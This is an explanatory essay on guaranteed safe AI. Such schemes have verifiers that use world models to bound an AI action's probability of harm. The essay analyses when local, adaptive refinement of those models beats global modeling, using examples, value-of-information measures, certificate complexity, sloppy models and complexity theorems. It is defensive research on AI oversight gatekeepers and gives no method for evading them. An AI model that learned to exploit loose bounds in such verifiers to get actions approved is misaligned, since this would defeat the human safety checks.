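# The limits of local refinement in world models used for AI safety guarantees

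## World models, safety bounds and local refinement

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for preventing AI systems from doing serious harm. Under such a scheme, an AI system proposes an action, and a separate procedure uses a mathematical model of the world to compute an upper bound on the probability that the action does harm. The action goes ahead only if that bound is low enough.

The bound is often too high, even for harmless actions, because the computation has to allow for everything the model leaves open. Engineers must then improve the model, but they rarely have the means to improve all of it. Local refinement adds detail or data only to the parts of the model that keep the bound loose, whereas uniform refinement treats every part alike. Engineers have used local refinement to check chip designs and software since the 1990s, sometimes with striking results. But it saves work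 only if a few parts of the model cause most of the looseness. If the causes are spread throughout the model, local refinement takes about as much work as global modeling, which means building a model that is accurate throughout.

### The three components

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* and described it as three components working together. The world model is a mathematical description of how actions change the world, including what is uncertain. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, or how probable they are allowed to be. The verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check an action or a whole plan against the specification. For a self-driving car, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification of ranked driving rules and a world model that covers the other parts of the car,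 the other road users, the road layout and the weather.

In the formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution would be enough for a fair die, where the odds are clear. The set represents Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, where nobody can defend any particular odds. A given driver's reaction to a robot car is closer to Knightian uncertainty than to a die roll. The specification then assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of an AI system's behaviour with a world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number.

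Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by strength from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1. At level 9, the verifier computes a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is never higher than the bound. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. These guarantees are relative to the world model, so an error in the model can undo them.

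A certificate is a mathematical object that proves a property and is usually much easier to check than to find. AI systems can do the finding, so finding proofs need not be the largest obstacle. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann makes this division of labour central to the research programme she directs at ARIA, a British government funding agency. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Its first plan, from 2024, was to build support for a rule that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". By May 2026 Ammann judged timely international agreement on such a rule less likely, and the programme had turned to general tools for AI-written proofs, with cybersecurity as the first application. Under both plans, the mathematical difficulty is to get a bound that is both true and tight.

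### Sound overapproximation and vacuous bounds

No model matches the world exactly, so the approach relies on sound overapproximations, which are models that allow everything the real system can do, and possibly more. If no behaviour in such a model leads to harm, none in reality does either, and the highest probability of harm that the model permits is an upper bound on the real one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, gives the example of a model in which a temperature stays below 50. This model can be perfectly correct without specifying an exact temperature.

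Cousot's *Abstract Interpretation in a Nutshell* represents every possible run of a computer program as a curve and the erroneous states as a forbidden zone. Testing follows only some of the curves and may miss a bad one. A sound overapproximation is a band wide enough to cover them all. If the band stays clear of the forbidden zone, the program is safe. But the band may overlap the zone where no curve runs, which causes a false alarm. A narrower band often removes the false alarm but takes more computation.

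When a guarantee bounds a probability, the counterpart of a false alarm is a bound that is true but far too high. A bound is called vacuous if it is too loose to inform any decision. The term is common in machine learning theory, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) illustrates it with a guarantee that a neural network will misclassify a new image with probability below 500%. The bound that the probability of harm is at most 1 is also vacuous, and it holds for any world model.

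A bound can be useless well before it reaches that point. Suppose the threshold for approval is a 1% chance of harm and the verifier computes a bound of 6.5%. The real risk might be 6% or 0.01%, so the bound is vacuous for deciding whether to approve the action.

Sceptics object that the world is too complex to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues give a standard reply, that a world model can and should include its own uncertainty, so that the strength of the guarantee reflects the reliability of the model. This is correct, and including uncertainty protects soundness, but it does not keep the bound below 1%. Whether good enough models exist for open-ended tasks remains in dispute.

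### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of a world in which someone acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each describing the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. For every state $s$ and action $a$, it gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that the next state is $s'$. The process is called Markov because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*). A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may use everything observed so far and may choose at random, though the simplest kind always takes the same action in the same state. The horizon is the number of steps, or the length of time, over which a guarantee must hold.

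Given a policy, the probability of harm follows by working backwards from the horizon. Write $h_k(s)$ for the probability of reaching a harmful state within $k$ steps of $s$. It equals 1 if $s$ is itself harmful, and with no steps left it is 0 for every other state. For those other states, with $a$ the action that the policy takes in $s$,

$$h_{k+1}(s)=\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,h_k(s').$$

However, this requires exact probabilities, and Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that these are often unavailable. An interval Markov decision process replaces each probability with a lower and an upper limit, and the verifier assumes the worst case within those limits. Researchers often describe this as a game against an adversary, "nature", that picks the probabilities.

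Finding the worst case at a single step is easy. For example, an AI system might propose to run a waterworks through a newly installed valve. The valve works normally with a probability between 90% and 99%, sticks with a probability between 1% and 8%, and fails harmfully with a probability between 0.1% and 5%. To find the worst case, we first give every outcome its lower limit, which uses up 91.1%. We then assign the remaining 8.9 percentage points, starting with the worst outcome. Harmful failure gets 4.9 points, which brings it to its limit of 5%, and sticking gets the other 4, which brings it to 5% as well. If a stuck valve leads to harm one time in five, the upper bound on the probability of harm is 5% plus a fifth of 5%, or 6%. If the true probabilities were at the harmless end of their ranges, the probability of harm would be 0.3%, so the difference is due entirely to uncertainty about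 this one valve.

Intervals also arise when there is enough data, because a finite model has to divide continuous quantities into cells. A tank's water level, for example, varies continuously, and two levels in the same cell may lead to later states with slightly different probabilities. An interval can cover both. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes how this includes the error from dividing the range in the model, where the verifier can account for it. Smaller cells give narrower intervals and a tighter bound, but they also increase the number of states to compute.

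A longer horizon also weakens the safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. A policy proved safe for $n$ steps in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error of 0.1% per step and a hundred steps, this lower bound is about 90.5%, well below the 99% needed to meet a 1% threshold.

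### Counterexample-guided refinement

It is obvious where to add detail when a model has one valve, but not when it has millions of states. The best-known method for finding where detail is needed comes from hardware verification. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues showed how a computer could start with a coarse model and determine automatically where to refine it.

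The coarse model is an abstraction that merges many states of the detailed system into each block. A block has an arrow to another block if any state in the first has an arrow to any state in the second. This makes the abstraction a sound overapproximation, but it also creates paths that the detailed system does not have. Their smallest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. If we merge green and yellow into a single block, "go", that block has an arrow to itself because green leads to yellow. The abstract light can therefore stay on "go" for ever. The real light always returns to red, but nobody can prove that from the abstraction.

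The method runs as a loop. A program builds the coarse model and tries to prove the specification on it. If the proof succeeds, the real system satisfies the specification too, and the loop ends. If it fails, the program produces a counterexample, a path through the blocks that violates the specification, and replays it on the detailed system. If some sequence of real states can follow the whole path, the engineers have found a genuine fault. Otherwise, the path was an artefact of the merging, so the program splits the block where the replay got stuck and tries the proof again.

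Clarke and colleagues work through a system of twelve states, merged into four blocks: 1 to 3, 4 to 6, 7 to 9 and 10 to 12. Suppose the last block is forbidden and the abstraction contains a path through all four blocks in order. A replay of that path on the original states starts from 1, 2 and 3 and can go on to 4, 5 and 6. In the third block it can reach only state 9, which has no arrow to the last block. The path looked possible because state 7 has such an arrow, but the replay never reaches state 7. Putting 7 and 9 in different blocks removes the false path and leaves the other three blocks unchanged. State 8 could go with either, and their program puts it with 7.

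Choosing the split that adds the fewest new blocks is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and the program instead uses a reasonable split that it can find fast. On a finite system the loop must end, because blocks shrink at every round and cannot be smaller than a single state. In the worst case, however, it ends only after splitting every block into single states, which reproduces the detailed system. For large or infinite systems, it may not finish in any useful time.

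In practice it often stops much sooner. The hardest test was a Fujitsu multimedia processor, which still had about 500 registers after Fujitsu's engineers simplified the design by hand. Two leading verification programs of the day failed on it. The new method abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, needed three refinements, and found a previously undetected bug. The gains were uneven on five smaller benchmark designs. Running time fell by about three quarters for one, a PCI bus, but there was little time to save on the three that were quickest to check.

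Probabilities complicate counterexamples. In chip verification, one bad path refutes the claim that nothing bad can happen. If the specification permits a 1% chance of harm, a bad path with a probability of 0.01% does not refute it by itself, and a counterexample may need many paths whose total probability exceeds 1%. In *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, Chadha and Viswanathan (2008) defined a suitable kind of counterexample and extended the abstraction-refinement loop to these processes.

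For models with intervals, researchers have also found more direct ways to choose what to split. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) selects the states with the greatest potential to reduce uncertainty about the specification. In *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (2024), splitting every element of the model doubles the number of states each round. Splitting only the elements that the system can reach under the policy in question tightened the bounds in the same way without that growth. *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction (extended version)* (2026) proposes repeating this kind of refinement until the bound drops below the safety threshold, but nobody has yet proved that the error shrinks to zero for the systems it studies.

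### Two plans with the same bound

In the waterworks example, the threshold for approval is a 1% chance of harm. Plan A depends on a pump, the new valve and an alarm. The verifier's upper bounds on the chance that each causes harm are 0.2%, 6% and 0.3%. The chance that at least one of them causes harm is no greater than the sum of these bounds, 6.5%, whether or not the failures are independent. The verifier therefore refuses the plan.

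Perfect knowledge of the pump and the alarm would not be enough for the plan to pass, because the valve alone would still contribute 6%. The engineers therefore test the valve and find that its probabilities are at the harmless end of their ranges. This lowers the valve's bound to 0.3% and the total to 0.8%, so the plan passes after one test. Decision-relevant uncertainty is uncertainty whose removal could change whether the action is approved. Here it was localized, meaning that it lay mostly in one identifiable part.

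Plan B changes the water pressure in 65 districts, each with a bound of 0.1%. The total is again 6.5%, so the verifier rejects this plan too. Suppose that testing a district cuts its bound to 0.01%. The first test lowers the total to 6.41%. After 61 tests the total is still 1.01%, and it takes a 62nd to bring it below the 1% threshold, to 0.92%. Testing the districts in a different order would not help, because they are all alike. Each district's bound is only a tenth of the threshold. This is spread uncertainty, which no small set of parts accounts for, and there are formal ways to measure how close a given case is to it.

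Combining the 65 bounds more exactly does not make plan B acceptable either. If the districts fail independently, the combined bound is about 6.3% instead of 6.5%. A design with redundant safeguards might be acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that when two independent safeguards must both fail before harm occurs, their failure probabilities multiply, so two bounds of 0.1% become one of 0.0001%. Plan B has no such redundancy, because a failure in any one district is enough to cause harm.

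Plan B is not especially dangerous either. With all 65 districts tested, its bound would be 0.65%, lower than the 0.8% at which plan A was approved. But testing every district is uniform refinement, and local refinement saves only three of those 65 tests. How much local refinement can help guaranteed safe AI depends on how many of the actions AI systems propose resemble plan A and how many resemble plan B.

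## What makes decision-relevant uncertainty localized or spread

Plans A and B were easy to tell apart because the verifier had a separate bound for each part and the total was their sum. Few real models divide this way. To locate the relevant uncertainty, engineers need a measure of how much the decision depends on each part. Decision theorists measure how much learning a part exactly would improve the decision on average. Complexity theorists count the facts someone must check to rule out all but one answer.

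### The value of information

*Value of Information* (2017) credits the decision theorists' measure to Raiffa and Schlaifer, who published it in 1961. It is now common in health economics. Suppose a model has unknown parameters $\theta$, and let $V_a(\theta)$ be the net value of action $a$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, define the expected value of perfect information as

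$$\text{EVPI}=E_\theta\big[\max_a V_a(\theta)\big]-\max_a E_\theta\big[V_a(\theta)\big].$$

The first term is the average result for someone who learns $\theta$ and then chooses. The second is the best average result for someone who has to choose now. For a single part $\phi$ of the parameters, the expected value of partial perfect information is

$$\text{EVPPI}(\phi)=E_\phi\big[\max_a E_{\theta\mid\phi}[V_a(\theta)]\big]-\max_a E_\theta\big[V_a(\theta)\big].$$

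Information has value only if it might change the decision. In an example from Jackson and colleagues, officials will adopt a policy to cut traffic pollution only if it prevents more than 500 strokes a year. The current estimate is 375, with a 95% interval from about 120 to 800, so they don't adopt it. If research put the true figure at 700, they would adopt the policy and prevent 200 more strokes a year than the minimum they require. If research put it at 200, they would gain nothing from the research because their decision would stay the same.

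Suppose approving a plan has a net value with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while refusing it is worth 0. The uncertainty is the sum of 100 independent, normally distributed parts of equal size, so each has a standard deviation of 0.1 and contributes 1% of the variance. Approving is the right choice on present knowledge, but there is a 31% chance that it is a mistake.

Learning some of the parts moves the plan's expected value up or down from 0.5. If those parts have a combined standard deviation of $s$, learning them is worth

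$$v(s)=s\,\varphi(0.5/s)-0.5\,\Phi(-0.5/s),$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. This is a form of the unit normal loss integral, which Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi (2023), in *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions*, extend to choices among three options.

| Equal parts learned | Value of learning them | Share of the full value |
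|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000005 | almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 4% |
| 25 | 0.042 | 21% |
| 50 | 0.100 | 50% |
| 90 | 0.180 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.198 | 100% |

One part is worth so little because it would have to fall at least five standard deviations below its mean to reverse the approval. The probability of this is about one in 3.5 million.

Suppose instead that the same total uncertainty is localized, with one part carrying 90% of the variance and the other 99 sharing the rest. Learning that part alone is then worth 0.180, as much as learning 90 of the equal parts, and learning the other 99 together is worth 0.008.

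With equal parts, an engineer who valued them one at a time would greatly underestimate the value of learning them all. The 100 separate values add up to about 0.0000005, but learning everything is worth 0.198. A procedure that tests a part only if that part alone repays the cost would test nothing, even when testing all 100 would be worth far more than it cost. Once 99 parts are known, learning the last one adds about 0.0018, more than 300,000 times the value of learning the first.

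*Estimating the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information in Health Economic Evaluations* (2015) proves that learning additional parameters never lowers the value of the information. But the value can rise very slowly at first. In 1984 Radner and Stiglitz pointed out that a little information may be worth nothing, because it is too weak to change any decision. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows that this depends on how one measures the amount of information, and that another natural measure gives diminishing returns from the start. But engineers usually pay per test, and in the 100-part example the value per test starts near zero.

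This would not happen if the decision were closer. With a mean of 0 instead of 0.5, the first part would supply 10% of the full value and the first 25 parts would supply half. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* lists three things that make a parameter worth learning: how uncertain the parameter is, how strongly it influences the result, and how uncertain the decision is.

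### Large, irreducible and interacting uncertainty

A parameter can be very uncertain and still be irrelevant to a decision. *Strategies for Efficient Computation of the Expected Value of Partial Perfect Information* gives a medical example in which learning the true value of either of two parameters would bring a large benefit. Learning the value of a third, the loss of healthy life from a persistent condition, would bring none, because no plausible value would change the choice of treatment. This held for a health service willing to pay $250 per year of healthy life. If it were willing to pay a different amount, the best treatment may change, and so may the parameters that matter.

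Some uncertainty remains however much data we collect. A pump with a well-established 2% chance of failing harmfully exceeds a 1% threshold, and more tests will only confirm the 2%. The formulas above average over this kind of chance in $V_a$, so "perfect information" does not include knowing which day the pump will fail. A plan that depends on many such pumps may be impossible to approve even with a perfect model of the world, because the plan itself is too risky.

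A model can also have the wrong structure, which better measurements of its parameters would not fix. *When is a model good enough?* (Strong and Oakley, 2014) extends value-of-information analysis to this case by placing error terms inside the model and deriving the expected value of improving it. This comes close to what local refinement needs, but someone must judge how wrong each part might be, and that judgement is itself very uncertain for poorly understood parts.

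Interactions between parts are harder to detect. Suppose a plan gains 1 if two valves are in the same position and loses 1 otherwise, and each valve is equally likely to be open or closed. Learning the position of one valve is worth nothing, because the other still matches it half the time, but learning both is worth 0.5. In a plant with 100 valves, this uncertainty is localized, since two valves account for all of it. An engineer who tested valves one at a time would still miss it, and there are 4,950 pairs to try.

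### How many facts settle an answer

The value of information requires a probability for everything unknown. A verifier that works with intervals and worst cases has no such probabilities, and for that setting certificate complexity is the more suitable measure. It applies to any yes-or-no question $f$ whose answer depends on $n$ yes-or-no facts. Write $a$ for the actual state of those facts. A certificate, in this narrower sense, is a set of facts that fixes the answer whatever the other facts may be. *On (Simple) Decision Tree Rank* (2022) defines the size of the smallest one as

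$$C(f,a)=\min\{|S| : f(a')=f(a)\text{ for every }a'\text{ that agrees with }a\text{ on }S\}.$$

The certificate complexity of $f$ is the largest value of $C(f,a)$ over all states $a$. The maximum over "yes" states can differ greatly from the maximum over "no" states, so computing them separately is often useful.

Suppose a plan does harm if any of $n$ parts fails. A verifier has to prove that the plan is safe, which requires checking all $n$ parts, since any unchecked part might fail. Proving that the plan is dangerous would require finding only one failed part. Redundancy can reverse this asymmetry, because if harm occurs only when all $n$ safeguards fail, finding one that works is enough to prove safety.

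Majority lies between these extremes. If harm occurs only when most of 101 parts fail, any 51 working parts prove safety. If each part is equally likely to work or fail, checking 100 of them leaves the answer open only 8% of the time. Parity requires complete knowledge. Suppose a lamp has $n$ switches, and flipping any one of them turns the lamp on or off. If every switch is equally likely to be up or down, learning the positions of any $n-1$ of them has no value of information, because the lamp is still equally likely to be on or off.

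A certificate includes only the facts needed to prove the answer, but finding those facts can require checking others. An engineer who has checked 100 of the 101 parts may have found 50 working and 50 failed, and must then check the last one too. *Instance complexity of Boolean functions* (2023) measures this gap by dividing the number of facts a strategy checks in each state by the size of the smallest certificate for that state. A question has low instance complexity if some strategy keeps this ratio small in every state.

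So far each check has covered one part, but anyone who can see the lamp needs only one look. *On the parity complexity measures of Boolean functions* (Zhang, 2010) analyses procedures in which one question can reveal whether the number of "yes" facts in any chosen group is odd. One such question settles the lamp, but questions of this kind hardly help with majority. *Parity Decision Tree Complexity is Greater Than Granularity* (Chistopolskaya and Podolskii, 2018) proves that majority takes exactly $n-B(n)+1$ questions, where $B(n)$ is the number of ones in $n$ written in binary, which gives 98 questions for 101 parts. Whether uncertainty is spread therefore depends partly on what engineers can observe.

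### Sloppy models

A water tank's level depends on the inflow minus the leakage. Someone who sees the level rise by 1 cm an hour knows that difference well, even if the inflow could be anywhere from 2 to 50 cm an hour. Measuring only the inflow, however precisely, would not be enough to predict the level.

Many biological models behave like this on a larger scale. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as metabolism and daily rhythms, each with about ten to more than 200 parameters. It calculated how much each model's behaviour changed as its parameters moved away from their published values in different directions, where a direction is a combination of parameters that change together. A small change in a "stiff" direction has a large effect, while even a huge change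 in a "sloppy" direction has almost none.

The sensitivities, which are the eigenvalues of a matrix of second derivatives, covered a factor of more than a million in all but one of the models. They were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no clear gap between important and unimportant parameter combinations. The stiff directions, meaning the most sensitive combinations, usually mixed many parameters and rarely lined up with a single one.

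Gutenkunst and colleagues then examined a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Some of them had earlier fitted its 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. The fit left every parameter uncertain by a factor of more than 50, yet it gave tight predictions of how the cells would respond to new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them. For one of these predictions, Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how accurately a laboratory would have to measure the parameters individually to predict equally well. Only 24 of the 48 mattered, but the laboratory would need all 24 to within 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range made the prediction useless, even with the other 23 measured accurately. In the case they show in detail, every parameter was more tightly constrained than after the original fit, but the prediction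 was still far worse.

The uncertainty that matters for a decision can be low-dimensional without being confined to any part an engineer could identify. A few experiments on the whole system were enough, whereas refining the model parameter by parameter would take nearly as much work as measuring everything relevant.

The pattern also appears outside biology. According to *Navigating through Economic Complexity* (2024), two or three combinations of parameters typically account for most of a model's sensitivity in two common kinds of economic model. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar structure in much real-world data. But nobody has a general theory of when to expect sloppiness. *Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (2026), which concerns a model of a power-grid generator, criticises the usual geometric account for failing to explain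 why sloppiness should hold or when it should fail. Without such a theory, we can't safely assume that a world model for checking AI actions will be sloppy.

Some researchers also dispute how far sloppiness is a property of the system. Tönsing, Timmer and Kreutz (2014), in *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models*, trace it to both the structure of the model and the choice of experiments, and present designs that remove it from a benchmark model. Hagen, White and Tidor (2013), in *Convergence in parameters and predictions using computational experimental design*, returned to the 48-parameter growth-factor model. They used a program to select, one at a time, the experiments that would reduce uncertainty most from 150,475 candidates. After an initial experiment, six simulated experiments brought the uncertainty in all parameter directions below 10%, and the predictions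 also converged.

Their result came from experiments that disturbed the whole network, so it does not support part-by-part measurement. Each experiment supplied 3,200 simulated readings, compared with 68 data points in the original study. *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), a review sympathetic to the sloppiness research, accepts that such estimates may be feasible but notes that they require considerable experimental effort.

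Hagen and colleagues also assumed in their simulations that the model had the right form. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) dropped that assumption. They built a more detailed version with 70 parameters to stand in for reality, and used it to simulate five experiments chosen in an earlier study to estimate the original model's 48 parameters precisely. Then they fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. Random noise alone would have produced a total squared error of about 7,000, but the error was never below 96,000. When they allowed for this error, the model's predictions ranged over almost every possible outcome.

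The chosen experiments had made the results depend on details that the smaller model left out. White and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem in real data on how intestinal cells survive radiotherapy. They estimated that the model's own error was 0.76 times the experimental noise with the original 19 experiments and twice the noise with 35.

A few combinations of parameters may determine a model's predictions under familiar conditions, while predictions about a new kind of action depend on other combinations. This seriously limits safety guarantees. The range of predictions from a fitted model is also not a sound bound unless it accounts for the mechanisms that the model omits.

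Sometimes a better choice of parts helps localize uncertainty by replacing many parameters with one part that can be measured. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) compares two models of the cell cycle in frog embryos. The detailed one has 13 free parameters. The simpler one has three, because it replaces a whole subnetwork with a single response curve that biologists have measured directly. Both reproduce the cycle. But when Gelens and colleagues required the correct period, about 85% of the scanned combinations of production and breakdown rates remained possible in the detailed model, compared with about 2% in the simpler one. They argue that fitting the detailed model to the same curve would not have closed the gap, because many settings of its internal parameters produce that curve.

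### Degeneration as a ratio of costs

These cases suggest a definition based on cost, since the number of uncertain parts can be misleading. Fix a plan, a safety specification and a threshold, along with the tests and model improvements that engineers can actually carry out. Let $K_{\text{local}}$ be the cost of reaching a justified decision by local refinement, including the cost of finding the parts to refine, and let $K_{\text{global}}$ be the cost of reaching it by global modeling. Then

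$$\rho=\frac{K_{\text{local}}}{K_{\text{global}}}.$$

Local refinement becomes nearly the same as global modeling when $\rho$ is close to 1. If every test takes the same effort, $\rho$ is about 0.33 for plan A (one test out of three) and 0.95 for plan B (62 out of 65).

Including the search can raise the ratio. In the majority example, a certificate needs 51 of the 101 parts, a ratio of about 0.5, but in the worst case the engineer checks all 101 and the ratio is 1. It can exceed 1 because a local procedure usually recomputes the bound after every round. The ratio also depends on what counts as a part. In the lamp example, it is 1 if engineers can only inspect switches, but they don't need to inspect every switch if somebody can look at the lamp.

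For a model that can grow, the trend in $\rho$ matters more than any single value. If $\rho$ falls towards zero as the model grows, local refinement saves an increasing share of the work. If it settles at one half, local refinement continues to halve the work, but the work still grows as fast as it does for global modeling. Theorems comparing adaptive with uniform refinement establish which case holds for particular classes of problem.

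A high ratio is not a problem when the whole model takes little work to refine. Plan A's engineers could have tested all three parts with little effort. But local refinement may not be feasible even when the ratio is low. If a global model would take a million times as much work as the budget allows, local refinement with a ratio of 0.001 would still take a thousand times as much as the budget allows.

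## Theorems on when adaptive refinement beats uniform refinement

Local refinement is adaptive because engineers use the results so far to decide what to refine next. They could instead choose all the measurements in advance. Information-based complexity, a branch of mathematics, compares the two approaches by counting the measurements each needs to guarantee a given accuracy. Its theorems help show for which problems the cost ratio $\rho$ can fall towards zero.

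A fixed list need not be uniform. If engineers already know that one valve is the weak point of a plant, they can put most of the list there. The theorems therefore measure only the benefit of learning from earlier results where to concentrate effort, not the full benefit of concentrating it.

The benefit of adaptive refinement can be large. Suppose a seal starts to leak at some unknown pressure between 0 and 1. *Approximation of Functions* (Krieg and Ullrich, 2026) gives the best possible guarantees for this kind of search. With $n$ tests at pressures fixed in advance, the estimate can be off by up to $1/(2(n+1))$. An engineer who always tests the middle of the remaining range reduces the maximum error to $1/2^{n+1}$. After ten tests, that is 0.05% of the range instead of 4.5%.

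### Convex, symmetric classes

For many other problems, adaptive refinement has almost no benefit. Let $F$ be the class of worlds that engineers consider possible, each described by a function $f$. Suppose $F$ is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its members, and symmetric, meaning that it contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. An example is the class of all deviations from a known baseline that change by at most 1 per unit of distance. Suppose also that the problem is linear, meaning that adding two functions adds both their measurements and the quantities to be estimated.

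Write $e_n^{\text{ada}}$ for the smallest worst-case error that any adaptive method can guarantee with $n$ measurements, and $e_n^{\text{fix}}$ for the smallest that a fixed list can guarantee. Then

$$e_n^{\text{ada}}\le e_n^{\text{fix}}\le 2\,e_n^{\text{ada}}.$$

Krieg and Ullrich trace this classical result to a 1980 book by Traub and Woźniakowski. The proof starts by running the adaptive method on the zero function, where every measurement gives 0. Let $P$ be the $n$ points it measures, and let $r$ be the largest answer for any function in the class that is zero on all of $P$. If $f$ is a function with answer $r$, then $-f$ is also in the class and zero on $P$, so the method returns the same estimate for both. Their answers are $r$ and $-r$, so the estimate is off by at least $r$ for one of them.

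Now use $P$ as a fixed list for every function in the class. If $f$ and $g$ give the same measurements, then $(f-g)/2$ is zero throughout $P$, and it belongs to the class because the class is convex and symmetric. Its answer is therefore at most $r$, so the answers for $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $2r$. An engineer who picks any function in the class that fits the measurements and uses its answer is therefore off by at most $2r$.

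The adaptive method gains so little because measurements that all return zero don't show where to measure next. Even the factor of 2 disappears when the answer is a single number, or when the task is to approximate a whole function and the error is measured at the point where it is largest. In those cases the best fixed list needs no more measurements than the best adaptive method.

### Finding the highest risk

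A safety check usually concerns the highest risk, not the whole risk function. Krieg (2019) proves in *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* that, for convex, symmetric classes of functions, finding a maximum is no easier than approximating the whole function. Suppose a deterministic search, run on the zero function, takes $n$ readings and then returns a point as the maximum. For any other function that is zero at these $n+1$ points, the search returns the same point, even if the function has a high peak elsewhere. So if $n$ readings are enough to find a point whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, $n+1$ readings are enough to approximate the whole function to within $\varepsilon$.

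The same limit applies to a yes-or-no check. Suppose a machine has a setting between 0 and 1, and its risk deviates from a known baseline by an amount that changes by at most 1 per unit change in the setting. The specification allows a deviation of up to 0.01, and the true deviation is zero everywhere. A sound verifier must rule out a larger deviation between readings, so every setting must be within 0.01 of a reading. This takes at least 50 readings, even if each is chosen using the results of earlier ones.

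Adaptive refinement does not always help, even when the class of functions is not convex. Krieg also studies functions of $d$ variables that are products of $d$ functions of one variable, which do not form a convex class. Once a method has found a point where such a function is not zero, it can learn the rest with fairly few readings by examining one variable at a time. But if the factors can vary sharply enough, any method needs at least $2^d$ readings in the worst case to find that point, which is more than a million for 20 variables.

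### Classes in which adaptive methods win

Symmetry is often unrealistic, since a probability of harm cannot be negative. Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2024), in *On the Power of Adaption and Randomization*, describe an example that Novak published in 1995. Infinitely many quantities $x_1,x_2,\dots$ form a binary tree in which $x_k$ has children $x_{2k}$ and $x_{2k+1}$. The quantities are nonnegative and sum to at most 1, and no child exceeds its parent. The task is to estimate all of them, and the overall error is the largest error in any one estimate.

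An adaptive method can read the top value first and then repeatedly read the two children of the largest value whose children are unread. Suppose it has taken $n$ readings, where $n$ is odd, and let $t$ be the largest value with unread children. By then the method has read the children of $(n-1)/2$ other values, each at least as large as $t$. An unread value $y$ cannot exceed $t$, so at least $(n+1)/2$ other values are at least as large as $y$. Together with $y$, these values add up to at most 1, so $y$ is at most $2/(n+3)$. If the method estimates every unread value as $1/(n+3)$, its error is at most $1/(n+3)$, which is 1% after 97 readings.

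A fixed list of individual readings does far worse. Suppose it omits a value on level $d$ of the tree, counting the top as level 1. The value's ancestors might all equal $1/d$ while the value itself is either $1/d$ or 0. The readings are the same in both cases, so the error in at least one of them is at least $1/(2d)$. To guarantee an error of at most 1%, the list must include every value on the first 49 levels, which takes more than 500 trillion readings.

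Fixed lists do better if one measurement can be a weighted sum of many values. Even then, Novak showed that their error is at least of order $1/(\sqrt n\log n)$, compared with $1/(n+3)$ for the adaptive method.

The zero function was the hardest case for symmetric classes, but here it is the easiest, because a zero at the top of the tree proves that every other value is zero. Engineers can use this whenever a coarse quantity limits many finer ones. For example, if no water flows into a branch of a network, no pipe in that branch can be leaking. The 65 districts of plan B had no such common quantity, so each needed its own test.

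### Limits on the gain

Novak also proved in 1995 that for convex classes without symmetry, adaptive methods can reduce the error by at most a factor of order $n^2$. In 2024, Krieg and colleagues lowered this to $n^{3/2}$. In October 2026, Krieg, Novak and Ullrich (2026), in *On the Power of Adaption and Randomization 2*, lowered it to $n$. They proved that a fixed list of $2n-1$ linear measurements has at most $27n$ times the error of the best adaptive method with $n$ measurements:

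$$e_{2n-1}^{\text{fix}}\le 27\,n\,e_n^{\text{ada}}.$$

The proof uses mixtures of $2n+1$ functions from the class, chosen so that the functions' answers are spread as widely as possible. Whatever $n$ measurements a method makes, many different mixtures fit the results, and a volume calculation shows that their answers must lie a certain distance apart.

This does not rule out large savings. With 97 measurements in Novak's tree, the adaptive error is at most 1%, but the theorem limits the fixed list's error only to about 26, which is uninformative because no value in the tree can exceed 1. The theorem also limits only the ratio of the errors, not the ratio of the numbers of measurements needed to reach a given error. If the fixed list consists of readings of individual values in the tree, its error falls only as fast as $1/\log n$, so even a modest improvement requires an enormous number of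 extra readings.

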